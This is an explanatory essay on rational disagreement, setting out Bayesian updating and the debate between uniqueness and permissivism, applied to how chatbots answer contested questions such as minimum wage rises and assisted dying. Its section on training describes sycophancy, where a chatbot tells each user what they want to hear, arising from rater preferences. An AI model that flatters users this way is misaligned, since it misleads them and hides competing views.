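# Rational disagreement and how AI models should represent contested questions

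## Why is it hard to say what a chatbot should answer when thoughtful people disagree?

Rational disagreement is disagreement in which nobody has reasoned badly. Philosophers dispute whether it can persist once people share all their evidence, and what a person should do on learning that someone equally competent has reached a different conclusion. A chatbot faces the same difficulty whenever a user asks a question on which informed people disagree, because it has to give some reply.

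One contested factual question is whether raising the US federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $17 an hour would reduce employment. The minimum has been $7.25 since 2009, and a 2023 bill would have raised it in yearly steps to $17 in July 2029. The Congressional Budget Office, which prepares economic estimates for Congress, gave a central estimate in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023) that about 700,000 more people would be without work that year. The office acknowledges that the effect is uncertain, and its online tool, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, notes that many studies have found little or no effect on jobs while many others have found substantial losses. *Workers Push Congress for a $25 Federal Minimum Wage* (McMorris, 2026) reports that workers and Democratic lawmakers now want $25.

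Whether euthanasia should be legal is a moral question. In the strict sense, euthanasia means that a doctor ends a patient's life at the patient's request, while in assisted dying the patient takes the last step with medical help. The arguments over both are much the same. In September 2026 the British House of Commons voted 286 to 270 against a bill to allow assisted dying in England and Wales for adults with fewer than six months to live, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. An almost identical bill had passed the year before by 23 votes, according to *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Pylas, 2026). The government took no side, and members voted by conscience.

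### Five ways to reply

A model, the trained program behind a chatbot, could give a verdict, such as that the rise would eliminate jobs or that the law should not allow euthanasia. A verdict makes most sense if anyone who weighed the evidence and arguments properly would have to accept it. If a careful reader could weigh the same material and reach a different conclusion, a model that gives a verdict presents one reasonable opinion as the only one.

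The chatbot could give a probability instead. In its forecast for the $17 wage, the Congressional Budget Office put a one-third chance on losses of up to 500,000 jobs, one third on losses between 500,000 and 1.4 million, and the last third on anything more extreme, including both larger losses and gains, according to The Washington Times (2023). So the chance of a loss is at least two thirds, and it is about 83% if gains and very large losses split the last third evenly, which is a guess. Anyone who reports such a number assumes either that the evidence supports one number or that this forecaster's number is the one to pass on. It is less clear what a percentage would measure for euthanasia. Someone who thinks moral claims are true or false can be 70% confident in one, but the figure is hard to interpret for someone who thinks they express attitudes.

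Even a cautious survey of views requires somebody to decide which views to include and how to describe their support. *Most minimum wage studies have found little or no job loss*, from the Economic Policy Institute, an advocacy think tank, puts the median effect at essentially zero across 21 studies of broad groups of low-wage workers. UC Irvine's *Reopening the minimum wage debate* (2026) describes a different summary, by the economist David Neumark and Peter Shirley, an official in West Virginia. They collected US studies from the early 1990s to 2021, most of which showed that raising the minimum wage lowers employment, especially among younger and less educated workers. These tallies conflict less than they seem to. A study that finds a small loss can count as "little or no job loss" in one and as a reduction in the other, and the institute's median leaves out studies confined to teenagers.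 Still, a model that tells a user what "most studies" find has to adopt one tally or explain the difference. If it gives equal room to a well-supported position and a poorly supported one, it creates false balance.

A chatbot could also give each user the answer they would like. It might tell a union organiser that a minimum wage rise would eliminate no jobs, and a restaurant owner that it would eliminate many. If the evidence supports only one answer, the chatbot has misled at least one of them. If the evidence allows either answer, both users may have received a defensible view, but neither has learned that the other view exists. Agreeing with users because they hold a view is called sycophancy. Giving a student the best case against euthanasia when they ask for it is different, because the student knows they are getting one side's argument.

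A model might also decline to take sides, as Andy Burnham, the prime minister, did over assisted dying. He did not vote, saying he did not want to "unduly influence the debate".

### Belief by degrees

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Evidence is any information a person has that bears on the claim, such as observations, studies and other people's reports. A prior is the person's credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. It measures how strongly the evidence favours the claim. If the ratio is above 1, the evidence supports the claim. If it is below 1, the evidence counts against the claim, and if it is exactly 1, the evidence makes no difference.

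Bayes' rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century English minister Thomas Bayes, connects these quantities. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 20% chance that her flatmate is at home. Her odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 1/4. From the street she sees that the kitchen light is on. She thinks the light would be on 90% of the time if her flatmate were in and 15% of the time if not, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.15 = 6. Her new odds are 1/4 × 6 = 3/2, which is a credence of 3/5, or 60%. If she had started at 50%, with odds of 1, she would have ended up with odds of 6 and a credence of about 86% after seeing the same light.

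The rule determines how far Anna should move, given her likelihood ratio, but not where she should start. Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who model rational belief this way, disagree about how much freedom that leaves. Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, imagine a person's credences before she has any evidence. Objective Bayesians, in their terms, think only one such starting point is rational, while subjective Bayesians think several are.

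This question is part of a wider dispute about whether people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. Uniqueness is the thesis that a body of evidence permits exactly one rational credence in any given claim. Permissivism is the view that some bodies of evidence permit more than one. The dispute becomes pressing when epistemic peers disagree, meaning people who are equally well informed and competent on a question, because neither can easily blame the other's view on ignorance or lack of skill.

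Uniqueness and permissivism differ in scope, which matters for chatbots. Jackson and LaFore point out in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* that uniqueness is a claim about every body of evidence, while permissivism needs only one exception and leaves open where the exceptions lie. A permissivist can therefore hold that the evidence on the shape of the Earth permits just one answer and that the evidence on the minimum wage permits several. If uniqueness is true, there is one right credence that a $17 minimum wage would lead to job losses, given what economists now know, even if nobody has worked it out.

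### Facts, values and shared evidence

Some disagreement about the minimum wage is about whether workers gain overall, rather than about employment. In 2024 California raised the minimum for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. In Marginal Revolution's *The CA Minimum Wage Increase* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok accepted estimates that wages in the sector rose by about 8%, that about 18,000 jobs disappeared, and that restaurant prices rose by more than 3%, and he concluded that this was no "big win for workers". A reply on The Sling, a site about competition policy, disagreed, arguing that a slight loss of jobs, if there was one, does not show that workers on the whole came out worse.

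Even if the two sides agreed on every figure, they could still differ over how to weigh a raise for most workers against job losses for a few and more expensive meals for everyone. That would be a disagreement about values, which more payroll data would not settle. Evidence bears directly on disagreements about facts, which concern what is or would be the case.

Real controversies mix factual and moral disagreements. In the assisted dying debate, the Catholic archbishop Richard Moth called the bill "wrong in principle", an objection that no medical study could answer. Zubir Ahmed, a member of parliament and cancer surgeon, made a factual point when he said that he is wrong as often as right about whether a patient has six months to live. Opponents' fear that relatives might press vulnerable people into dying is also partly factual, since researchers could look for such cases where assisted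 dying is legal. Even if a model reported the evidence on prognosis and coercion, it would still not have addressed how much weight a dying person's choice should carry.

Factual disagreements have different causes. Often people have different evidence. The economist Michael Reich studied the California rise using payroll and job-posting data from Square and Glassdoor, mobile phone locations, and menu prices from DoorDash. *Economists warned California not to raise the minimum wage to $20* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he found weekly wages up 11% and no fall in employment. In *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage*, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues (2025) used employment statistics from the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages and the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. They estimated that employment was about 3.5% lower after two years than it would otherwise have been.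 Two people who had each read only one of these studies might agree after reading the other.

Reading each other's papers does not always resolve a disagreement between researchers. Clemens and Dube have each discussed the other's results in print, and they still differ. In *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage*, Dube (2026) used the same two sets of statistics, though over a shorter period, to estimate the own-wage elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment for each 1% rise in average pay. A standard comparison with other states gave −0.19. When Dube reweighted those states so that their earlier history matched California's, the estimate was −0.04. Since wages rose by about 7%, the first estimate implies a loss of roughly 1.3% of jobs and the second a loss of 0.3%. Across 32 versions of the analysis, the elasticity ranged from −0.29 to +0.26.

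In one case, the two sides used nearly identical evidence. Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer examined 138 minimum wage rises in US states between 1979 and 2016 and found no overall loss of jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, used the same data sources and years and found significant losses. Much of the difference comes from the earlier team's choice to divide the number of jobs in a state by its population in each quarter. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez report that population tends to fall after a minimum wage rise, so this ratio can stay steady while jobs disappear. When they held population constant, they found losses. They also counted jobs at every wage level, whereas the earlier team counted only those paying from $4 below the new minimum to $5 above it.

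Uniqueness and permissivism are theses about cases like this one, where people share the same evidence but reach different conclusions. Such a case does not by itself favour permissivism, because one side may have made a mistake. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think the other side made one.

### Where a model's answer comes from

A default answer is the answer a model gives when neither the user nor the developer (the business that builds a product on the model) has asked for a particular viewpoint. A model can have one even if nobody wrote it or thought about the question beforehand.

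Chatbots run on language models, which take in text and calculate the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The model produces a reply by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different replies.

The probabilities initially come from training data, a vast collection of web pages, books and other writing. The company adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts well what comes next in this text. On the minimum wage, the collection will include journal articles, union leaflets, trade association briefings and many arguments between strangers. How often people have written a claim affects the probability the model gives it, but that frequency is a poor guide to how well the evidence supports the claim. It is also a poor guide to how many people believe the claim, because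 some people write far more than others.

A model with only this training tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it, so companies train it further on preferences. Human raters choose the better of two replies to the same question, or another model chooses by following principles written by the company. The company then adjusts the model to make replies like the chosen ones more likely. If raters prefer hedged replies about euthanasia, the model will hedge. If they prefer replies that match their own opinions, they train it to be sycophantic, even if no one intended that.

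A chatbot's answer also depends on standing instructions, which the company or developer places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. An instruction to present several perspectives on political topics can quickly change the default answer without any new training. The user's wording matters too, so "Why do minimum wages destroy jobs?" may get a different reply than "Do minimum wages destroy jobs?"

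Current models can look up studies and reason through them before they reply, so their default answers need not repeat the training text. But training partly determines which studies a model treats as reliable and how far a new one shifts its answer, so it acts in part like a person's prior. The largest chatbots have hundreds of millions of weekly users. People who ask the same model a question about wages or dying largely get one starting point, while they would probably hear several if they asked several friends.

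## How could two people with the same evidence hold different beliefs and both be rational?

Paleontologists who have read the same papers still disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and jurors who sat through the same trial disagree about guilt. The philosopher Gideon Rosen thought it "obvious that reasonable people can disagree" in such cases, and *Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield, 2014) takes them as a reason to accept permissivism. But the cases do not show how permissivism could be true. If two people have the same evidence and reach different conclusions, something besides the evidence must explain the difference. A permissivist has to say what that is and why it is not a fault in either person.

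### What permissivists allow

Some permissivists claim only that two people with the same evidence could rationally hold different credences. Others add that one person could rationally hold any of several credences. Wu (2023) explains in *A Defense of Impurist Permissivism* that the claim about one person implies the claim about two, because if either of two credences would be rational for you, someone else with your evidence could hold the one you reject. The reverse does not follow, because your evidence and your way of weighing it might together leave you only one rational credence, while a colleague who weighs it differently should hold another. *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence* points out that permissivism requires only that the evidence alone not determine the rational credence, even if the evidence and a person's standards together do.

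Permissivism about credences also differs from permissivism about outright belief, where the options are to believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment. Suppose the evidence supports exactly one credence, 0.8, that a $17 minimum wage would cause job losses. Someone whose threshold for belief is 0.75 will believe that jobs would be lost, while someone whose threshold is 0.9 will suspend judgment. Pettigrew (2021) notes in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* that one might think rationality lets each person choose a threshold. If so, the two can rationally differ in belief while having the same credence.

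The width of the permitted range matters at least as much. Pettigrew contrasts a view on which the evidence permits any credence between 0.75 and 0.77 with one that permits anything from 0.1 to 0.9. A narrow range may reflect only human limits. If the evidence supported a credence of exactly 0.7, nobody could work that out to many decimal places, and it would be harsh to call 0.71 irrational. Titelbaum and Kopec go further, holding that in most cases the evidence by itself doesn't support any exact figure. Only a wide range would allow both sides to be rational in most political disputes, where one side believes a claim and the other believes its opposite.

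Permissivists also disagree about how often the same evidence permits more than one rational belief. Some think this happens only when the evidence is very complex or very thin. Pettigrew's complex case is the American presidential election of 2020, two days after the vote. The districts still to be counted favoured Joe Biden, but the analysts who said so had just made a run of bad predictions, and parties rarely won back the presidency after one term. Pettigrew's friends had all seen the same data, and their confidence in a Biden win ranged from middling to almost certain. The thin case is Pettigrew's six-year-old godson, who knew the names of the three candidates and almost nothing else. The boy could assign each candidate a credence of one third, or he could assign one half to Biden winning and one half to Biden losing. It is hard to say which division rationality requires.

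### Different starting points

Subjective Bayesians, who accept more than one rational set of priors, have the simplest explanation of rational disagreement. Suppose two economists, Ben and Clara, have priors of 0.3 and 0.7 that a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment. They then read the same studies and agree that the results are four times as probable if the rise would reduce employment as if it would not. Ben's odds go from 3/7 to 12/7, a credence of about 0.63, and Clara's go from 7/3 to 28/3, or about 0.90. If the results had been 100 times as probable, their credences would have ended up much closer.

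| | Ben | Clara | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the studies | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| After a likelihood ratio of 4 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| After a likelihood ratio of 100 | 0.98 | 0.996 | 0.02 |

So if both priors were rational, the weaker evidence leaves much room for disagreement and the stronger evidence leaves almost none, because it pushes both credences towards 1. But Clara's odds remain about 5.4 times Ben's, because both multiply their odds by the same number.

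Shared evidence can even widen a disagreement for a while. Suppose Ben gives a probability of 0.01 to the more dramatic claim that the rise would eliminate a fifth of all low-wage jobs, and Clara gives it 0.10. After evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, Ben is at 0.09 and Clara is at 0.53, so the gap between them has grown from 9 percentage points to about 43. They would need much more evidence in the same direction before their estimates were close again. If Ben had started at exactly 0, no evidence could have changed his mind, since zero odds stay at zero whatever he multiplies them by.

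Independent evidence adds up quickly. Three independent studies with a likelihood ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 64. But several of the minimum wage studies use the same employment statistics, so multiplying their ratios would count some of the information twice. Most past increases were also much smaller than one from $7.25 to $17, which limits what the studies can show about an increase that large.

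Bayesians have proved that people with different priors will almost certainly converge if they keep receiving shared evidence, provided they agree on the likelihoods, neither rules out anything the other considers possible, and the evidence can distinguish between the possibilities. But the philosopher of science John Earman, quoted by Titelbaum and Kopec, objected that long-run convergence cannot explain why scientists agree about the evidence they have now. Eventual agreement also doesn't help two economists who have to advise Congress this year.

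People often disagree about the likelihoods too. Suppose a study finds that the number of jobs per resident held steady after a minimum wage rise. Ben thinks this finding had a probability of 0.8 if the rise eliminated no jobs and 0.2 if it eliminated some, so his likelihood ratio for job losses is 0.25. Clara accepts Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez's argument that population tends to fall after a rise, which can hide job losses. She agrees with Ben's 0.8 but replaces his 0.2 with 0.6, so her ratio is 0.75. Even if both had started with a probability of 0.5 for job losses, Ben would now be at 0.20 and Clara at 0.43. Clara would need about five independent studies of this kind to move as far as Ben moves after one.

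Disagreement is harder to resolve when one person takes the evidence to favour a claim and the other takes it to count against it. *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (Walker, 2022) describes two hikers who are out of contact during an American election. Both saw the same polls before they left. One thinks the Democrat won, because she was ahead, and the other thinks the Republican won, because the Republican's support was rising. They disagree about how long such trends last. Suppose two people each start with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and one assigns each piece of evidence a likelihood ratio of 2 while the other assigns it 1/2. After five pieces of evidence, their credences will be about 0.97 and 0.03. More evidence will not reconcile them unless some of it bears on the likelihoods.

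This calculation shows how much disagreement would remain if people could rationally use different priors or likelihoods. It doesn't prove permissivism, because a defender of uniqueness can say that only one of the priors was rational, or that what economists know about population and wages supports only one likelihood for the study.

### Different ways of weighing evidence

Schoenfield argues that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree because they can have different epistemic standards. A person's standards are their way of getting from any body of evidence to a belief or credence, and they take it to be a good guide to the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are priors and conditional probabilities, but someone who has never heard of Bayes also has standards, such as a preference for simple explanations. Schoenfield compares the evidence to a set of dials, one for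 each rational set of standards. The dials all agree on some questions and point to different answers on others, but no single dial points to both a claim and its opposite.

Schoenfield thinks that uniqueness, by contrast, requires implausible facts. If you have seen only black ravens, there must be an exact number of sightings at which it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. She finds it hard to see how anyone could work out by reasoning that 28 ravens are enough and 27 are not. A defender of uniqueness could reply that the number exists but nobody can find it. This position is consistent, but it leaves many exact facts about rationality without an explanation.

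Willard-Kyle (2016) argues in *Do Great Minds Really Think Alike?* that people with the same evidence can hold contradictory beliefs, without either side making a mistake, because they weigh the virtues of a theory differently. For example, economists have a simple model in which employers buy less labour when it costs more, and more complicated ones in which employers have enough power over wages that a moderate rise need not eliminate jobs. Someone who cares a lot about simplicity will want stronger evidence before giving up the simple model than someone who cares more about explaining the studies that don't fit it.

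Titelbaum and Kopec hold much the same view, stated in terms of methods of reasoning, but they argue for it separately. Kopec thinks it is rational to believe whatever best serves your goals as an inquirer, and people may have different goals. Titelbaum starts from a puzzle about the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and first observed before some future date, or if it is blue and not first observed before then. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue. If these observations support "all emeralds are green" better than "all emeralds are grue", then the correct way of reasoning must favour some words over others. Nobody could learn from observation which words to favour, because they would already need to know that to tell what their observations support. Titelbaum concludes that either people cannot find out what their evidence supports, or they know which words to favour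 without any evidence, or no single method of reasoning is correct, and he prefers the last option.

### Truth, error and risk

In *The Will to Believe* (1897), the American philosopher William James observed that we have two aims in forming beliefs, "Believe truth!" and "Shun error!" These aims compete because the more we believe, the more truths we can gain and the more errors we risk. James thought individuals could decide for themselves how to balance the two.

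For outright belief, this leads to permissivism. Pettigrew explains the reasoning with a model from Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one −W, and suspending judgment 0. If your credence in a claim is p, the expected value of believing it is pR − (1 − p)W, which is above zero when p is greater than W / (R + W). Someone who thinks an error is twice as bad as a truth is good will believe a claim when their credence is above 2/3, and someone who thinks it is four times as bad will wait until their credence is above 4/5. With a shared credence of 0.75, the first person believes and the second suspends judgment. But the argument does not cover people who believe opposite things. As long as both think error is at least as bad as truth is good, each will believe a claim only if their credence in it is above one half, and a shared credence cannot be above one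 half for both a claim and its negation.

Wu argues that practical stakes can have a similar effect, so a minister drafting a wage bill might need more evidence to believe the bill is safe than someone discussing it over dinner. Traditional epistemologists accept that the minister should be more careful about acting, but they think only evidence and other factors connected with truth make a belief rational.

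Thomas Kelly suggested that James's point might work for credences too. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, describes a case like Kelly's in which two people agree that their evidence favours the Democrat in an election. The one who cares more about truth has a credence of 0.7, and the one who cares more about avoiding error has 0.6. Horowitz argues that the difference in values cannot justify the difference in credence. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Someone at 0.7 expects an inaccuracy of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 from staying there. Moving to 0.6 would raise it to 0.22, and every other credence also does worse than 0.7. The other measures that theorists usually accept as rational share this feature. So whichever of these measures people use, they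 will expect their present credence to do best, and caring more about avoiding error gives them no reason to move towards the middle.

Pettigrew accepts this argument but brings in attitudes to risk earlier, when a person chooses priors. Before you have any credences, you cannot calculate an expected penalty, so you can only compare how each possible prior would do in the best case, the worst case and any cases in between. Pettigrew thinks rational people can weigh these cases differently. Suppose there are only two possibilities, and you give the best case a weight of 0.7 and the worst case 0.3. For a prior x of 0.5 or more, the weighted penalty is 0.7(1 − x)² + 0.3x², which is lowest at x = 0.7. By symmetry, a prior of 0.3 does equally well. In this simplified case, a single person following the rule could start where either Ben or Clara did. Someone who gives the best case no more weight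 than the worst has to start at 0.5.

After that, Pettigrew has everyone update by Bayes' rule, so the differences in priors carry through to later credences. This allows a wide range of rational credences across people with different attitudes to risk, and a narrower range for each person. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the range for each person. He would build the fear of error into the measure of accuracy that people use when they choose priors, so that each attitude to risk would ideally allow only one prior. Ben and Clara could still differ under his proposal.

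### Why this is not relativism

A permissivist thinks the question of whether a $17 minimum wage would reduce employment has the same answer for Clara and Ben. If it would, Clara's 0.90 was closer to the truth than Ben's 0.63, even if Ben reasoned just as well. Walker accurately calls permissivism a kind of relativism, because it makes the rationality of a belief depend on a person's standards. The truth of the belief does not depend on those standards.

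Most permissivists also think that many credences are irrational whatever your standards. As Horowitz notes, many hold that anyone who knows a coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads, and that anyone whose evidence logically guarantees a claim should be certain of it. In *Plausible Permissivism*, Titelbaum and Kopec discuss an example from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. A man has bought grapes at the same shop fifteen times and never had rotten ones. With no other information, it would be unreasonable for him to think today's grapes have a 2/3 chance of being rotten. But Suppes could not say which probability would be best, and ruling out a few unreasonable priors is much weaker than ruling out all but one.

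Some permissivists cannot dismiss the man's prior so easily. Extreme subjective Bayesians, such as Titelbaum, accept any priors that obey the laws of probability, so they have to say that someone with very strange beliefs may be unusual without being irrational. Moderate subjective Bayesians can exclude priors that prevent people from learning from experience or that lead them to expect the opposite of what they have seen.

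The limits on priors also limit what people can rationally believe later. Suppose the evidence permits only priors between 0.3 and 0.7, and everyone agrees that some new evidence has a likelihood ratio of 100. Rational credences must then lie between about 0.98 and 0.996. On these assumptions, a permissivist should say that someone who still thinks the question is a toss-up has made a mistake.

### Doubts about the examples

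In the cases of the jurors and the paleontologists, defenders of uniqueness can say that the two sides have different evidence or that one side has made a mistake. They can also say, as *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes, that the evidence supports a range rather than a single number. The one rational attitude might then be "somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9", and Ben and Clara would both be too definite.

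Alvin Goldman pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, for example, but have different memories of how liars behave. Schoenfield accepts this explanation for some cases but doubts that it explains the disagreement among the paleontologists, whose relevant evidence is mostly in books and papers that all of them can read. She adds that if every small difference in life experience counted as relevant evidence, we could seldom say that an expert has more of it than a layperson. This is a good reason not to attribute every disagreement to unshared evidence, but it does not show that any two paleontologists have exactly the same evidence, which a clean counterexample to uniqueness would need.

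In *Alleged Counterexamples to Uniqueness*, Ross (2021) supposes that two jurors who disagree have the same evidence, but denies that both are ideally rational, meaning that they make no mistakes about what the evidence supports. One or both may have made a subtle mistake and still be rational in a looser sense. Our feeling that neither juror is unreasonable would then be correct, but it would not count against uniqueness, the view that a body of evidence supports only one rational attitude toward a claim.

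Ross has a similar reply to a case that Titelbaum and Kopec call the Reasoning Room. Ten people with the same evidence but different methods of reasoning judge a long series of claims. Each time, nine reach one conclusion and one reaches the opposite, and the nine are always right. The odd one out changes unpredictably, so in the long run each person is right 90% of the time. It seems unfair to call any of the ten methods irrational when all have the same excellent record. Ross objects that the argument is circular, because a defender of uniqueness will deny that more than one of the methods is ideally rational. The objection is logically correct, but a defender who makes this denial must accept that one method can be ideally rational and another not, even when both are right equally often.

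Ross accepts one counterexample to uniqueness. Suppose God tells you that it will rain in Canberra tomorrow if you believe it will rain, and stay dry if you believe it will stay dry. Either belief would be true if you held it, so either seems rational. Ross therefore limits uniqueness to beliefs whose accuracy does not depend on whether you hold them, which include beliefs about the minimum wage and nearly everything else people argue about.

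Defenders of uniqueness may give permissivists much of what they wanted by retreating to ideal rationality. If two people can disagree on the same evidence and be equally rational by ordinary human standards, Rosen's observation about jurors is true in the sense most people care about. Schoenfield suggests in the abstract of a talk, *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, that on some views the dispute is now close to merely verbal. But it is still substantive for anyone who asks what the evidence supports, because defenders of uniqueness think this question has a single answer even when nobody can be blamed for missing it. Critics of permissivism also worry that our beliefs would be arbitrary if there were no single answer.

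### Can permissivism explain why philosophers disagree?

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries while drawing on largely the same arguments. If uniqueness is true, at most one side in each dispute has responded to those arguments correctly, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the other sides are just as able. Permissivism seems to avoid this problem, but Walker doubts that it works when there are more than two sides. In ethics, for example, a survey Walker cites found that 25.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards deontology (which bases ethics on duties), 23.6% consequentialism (on results), and 18.2% virtue ethics (on character).

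Walker imagines four political philosophers, John Rawls, Robert Nozick, Gerald Cohen and Robert Goodin, who each hold a different theory of justice, exactly one of which is true. If Rawls has a credence of 0.52 in his own theory, he has 0.48 left for the other three, or 0.16 each if he divides it equally. He must then think himself more than three times as likely to be right as any one of his colleagues. All four can reason this way, although three of them must be wrong. Their credences in their own theories add up to 2.08, when the probabilities of the four theories should add up to 1. If two people on opposite sides of a question each gave their own view 0.52, the total would exceed 1 by only 0.04. Walker thinks it is implausible to extend permissivism to the larger excess.

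The size of the excess is not a very convincing measure, because it grows with the number of people even if no two of them are far apart. Rawls and Nozick differ by 0.36 over Rawls's theory, less than Ben and Clara did before they read any studies. Anyone who accepts that both economists were rational has no special reason to deny that the four philosophers are.

Walker's worry about truth is harder to answer. Even if God assured all four that they had reasoned perfectly, Rawls would still need a reason to think that his standards had led him to the truth when three equally rational sets of standards had not. Schoenfield answers that nobody can justify their most basic standards without relying on them, and that anyone who insisted on such a justification would end up doubting everything. Walker replies that if all four trust their own standards on these grounds, three of them will be misled.

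Walker allows that Rawls might rationally give his own theory a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.2, so that it is his favourite but still probably false. Many philosophers take more confident positions than that. The argument about the number of competing views also has much less force when there are only two, as in the disputes over whether abortion is permissible, which is one of Walker's examples, and whether the law should allow euthanasia.

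## What are the arguments that the evidence allows only one rational belief?

If the evidence makes it equally rational to believe that abortion is permissible and to believe that it is not, which belief a person ends up with seems to be a matter of luck. The philosopher Roger White used this worry to argue for uniqueness in 2005. Later defenders have written less about luck and more about what people gain by being rational and by expecting each other to be rational.

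### White's pill

Wu explains White's argument with a juror in a murder trial. Suppose she ignores the evidence and swallows one of two pills at random. One makes people believe that the defendant, Sam, is guilty, and the other makes them believe he is not. Her belief would plainly be irrational. White thinks that a juror who studies the evidence, and decides that it permits either belief, is no better off. In outline, the argument runs:

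1. If a juror can rationally recognise that her evidence permits either belief, then she can rationally let something arbitrary settle which one she holds, and know that she is doing so.
2. Nobody can rationally do that.
3. So no juror can rationally recognise that her evidence permits either belief.

On this argument, the evidence may still sometimes permit both beliefs, as long as the juror doesn't realize that it does. But a juror who became a permissivist halfway through the trial, and applied the view to her own case, would have to give up her verdict.

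White also argues that if the evidence permits both verdicts, reasoning from it is no more reliable than chance. He expects informed people to divide about evenly in such cases, so only about half of them will be right, and a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random would do as well. He doesn't think appealing to each person's own standards helps, because chance may have determined those standards. He imagines a student who has all the evidence about some claim but doesn't know what to make of it. MIT would teach her standards that favour the claim, and Berkeley would teach her standards that favour its opposite, so she might as well form her opinion by choosing the school with the weather she prefers.

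Titelbaum and Kopec reply that chance also determines what evidence people have. A student might go to a college that presents true evidence for evolution or to one that presents a misleading selection of true evidence against it. White accepts this kind of luck, such as when he learned the year of David Hume's birth by opening a book at random, because evidence usually points towards the truth. Titelbaum and Kopec answer that people's standards are usually reliable too, at least on everyday questions, partly because evolution and culture have removed bad ones. In their Reasoning Room, where nine people out of ten are right each time, someone who received one of the ten methods at random would be right 90% of the time, while someone who took a random pill would be right half the time.

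The reply depends on the nine-to-one split. If the ten people had divided five to five on every claim, their average accuracy would have been 50%, the same as the pill's, however carefully they reasoned. One of them might have done much better than the others, but she would need a reason to think she was that person. So the reply works well where reasonable methods mostly agree and is weakest on questions that divide informed people evenly, which are the ones permissivists most want to explain.

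Wu holds that something other than the evidence can settle a belief without working like a coin toss. For example, a juror who wants stronger evidence because a wrongful conviction would be terrible is following a consistent policy. But as with James's two aims, it is hard to see how such a policy could justify opposite beliefs.

### Defending a starting point

Richard Feldman argues that two people who disagree cannot both reasonably keep their beliefs once they have shared their evidence and discussed the question fully. They may still disagree because they have different standards, which Feldman calls starting points. In his view, after such a discussion these standards are open to debate like anything else, and each person needs "a reason to prefer one over the other". If only one of them has such a reason, the other should give way, and if neither does, neither can reasonably carry on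 as before.

Titelbaum and Kopec offer permissivists two answers. People may have reasons for their standards that are not evidence, such as their goals as inquirers. Or they may need no reasons, because their standards are what they use to weigh reasons. But the second answer would also protect a conspiracy theorist who counts every official denial as confirmation. A permissivist who wants to exclude the conspiracy theorist has to give grounds for doing so, and Feldman can then ask why similar grounds would not decide between the remaining standards.

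There may be good reasons to reject the conspiracy theorist's standards but none for choosing between two careful economists' standards. Feldman's demand is also hard for his own side to meet, because someone who believes in a single correct standard would need a reason to prefer it that did not already depend on it.

### Why be rational?

*How permissive is rationality?* (2021) discusses Sophie Horowitz's test of whether a theory of rationality can explain why rationality is worth having. If only one credence is rational, the explanation seems easy, because anyone who has that credence will expect it to be more accurate than any other. Horowitz argues that moderate permissivists, who accept a range of credences as rational and reject the rest, have no such explanation.

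Suppose the evidence permits any credence from 0.3 to 0.7, and Clara's is 0.7 while Ben's is 0.3. With the squared measure of inaccuracy, Clara expects a credence of x to have an inaccuracy of 0.21 + (x − 0.7)². This is 0.37 for Ben's credence, which is rational, and 0.2104 for a credence of 0.72, which is irrational because it is outside the range. If rationality is worth having because it leads to accuracy, Clara should expect rational credences to be more accurate than irrational ones, but she expects Ben's credence to be less accurate than 0.72.

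A permissivist can reply that Clara should compare the credences inside and outside the permitted range as groups. If she had to give a stranger a random credence, she would expect an average inaccuracy of about 0.26 from inside the range and 0.38 from outside it. *Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* develops a defence that likewise depends on how broadly one describes a way of forming beliefs. But Clara would still rather the stranger had 0.72 than 0.3. She seems to value closeness to her own credence, regardless of whether the stranger's credence is in the permitted range.

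Schoenfield argues in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality* that defenders of uniqueness have more trouble with Horowitz's question than permissivists do. She imagines villagers who already form beliefs using the methods they think are most likely to make those beliefs accurate. Their methods leave some questions open, such as whether to have a credence of 0.632 or 0.633 that it will rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day. A missionary offers them pills that would give them the one rational credence. The village chief, who cares deeply about accuracy, asks why he should want a pill.

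The missionary cannot promise that the rational credence will be closer to the truth, because rational people sometimes have misleading evidence. She argues instead that perfectly rational people expect their own credences to be the most accurate. The chief replies that they can expect this of "the rational credence" only if they are certain which credence is rational, and she has admitted that they may not be. Schoenfield allows that a defender of uniqueness could treat it as a basic fact that we should expect rational credences to be accurate. That would be consistent, but it would not explain why the chief should take the pill.

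### Whose beliefs should you adopt?

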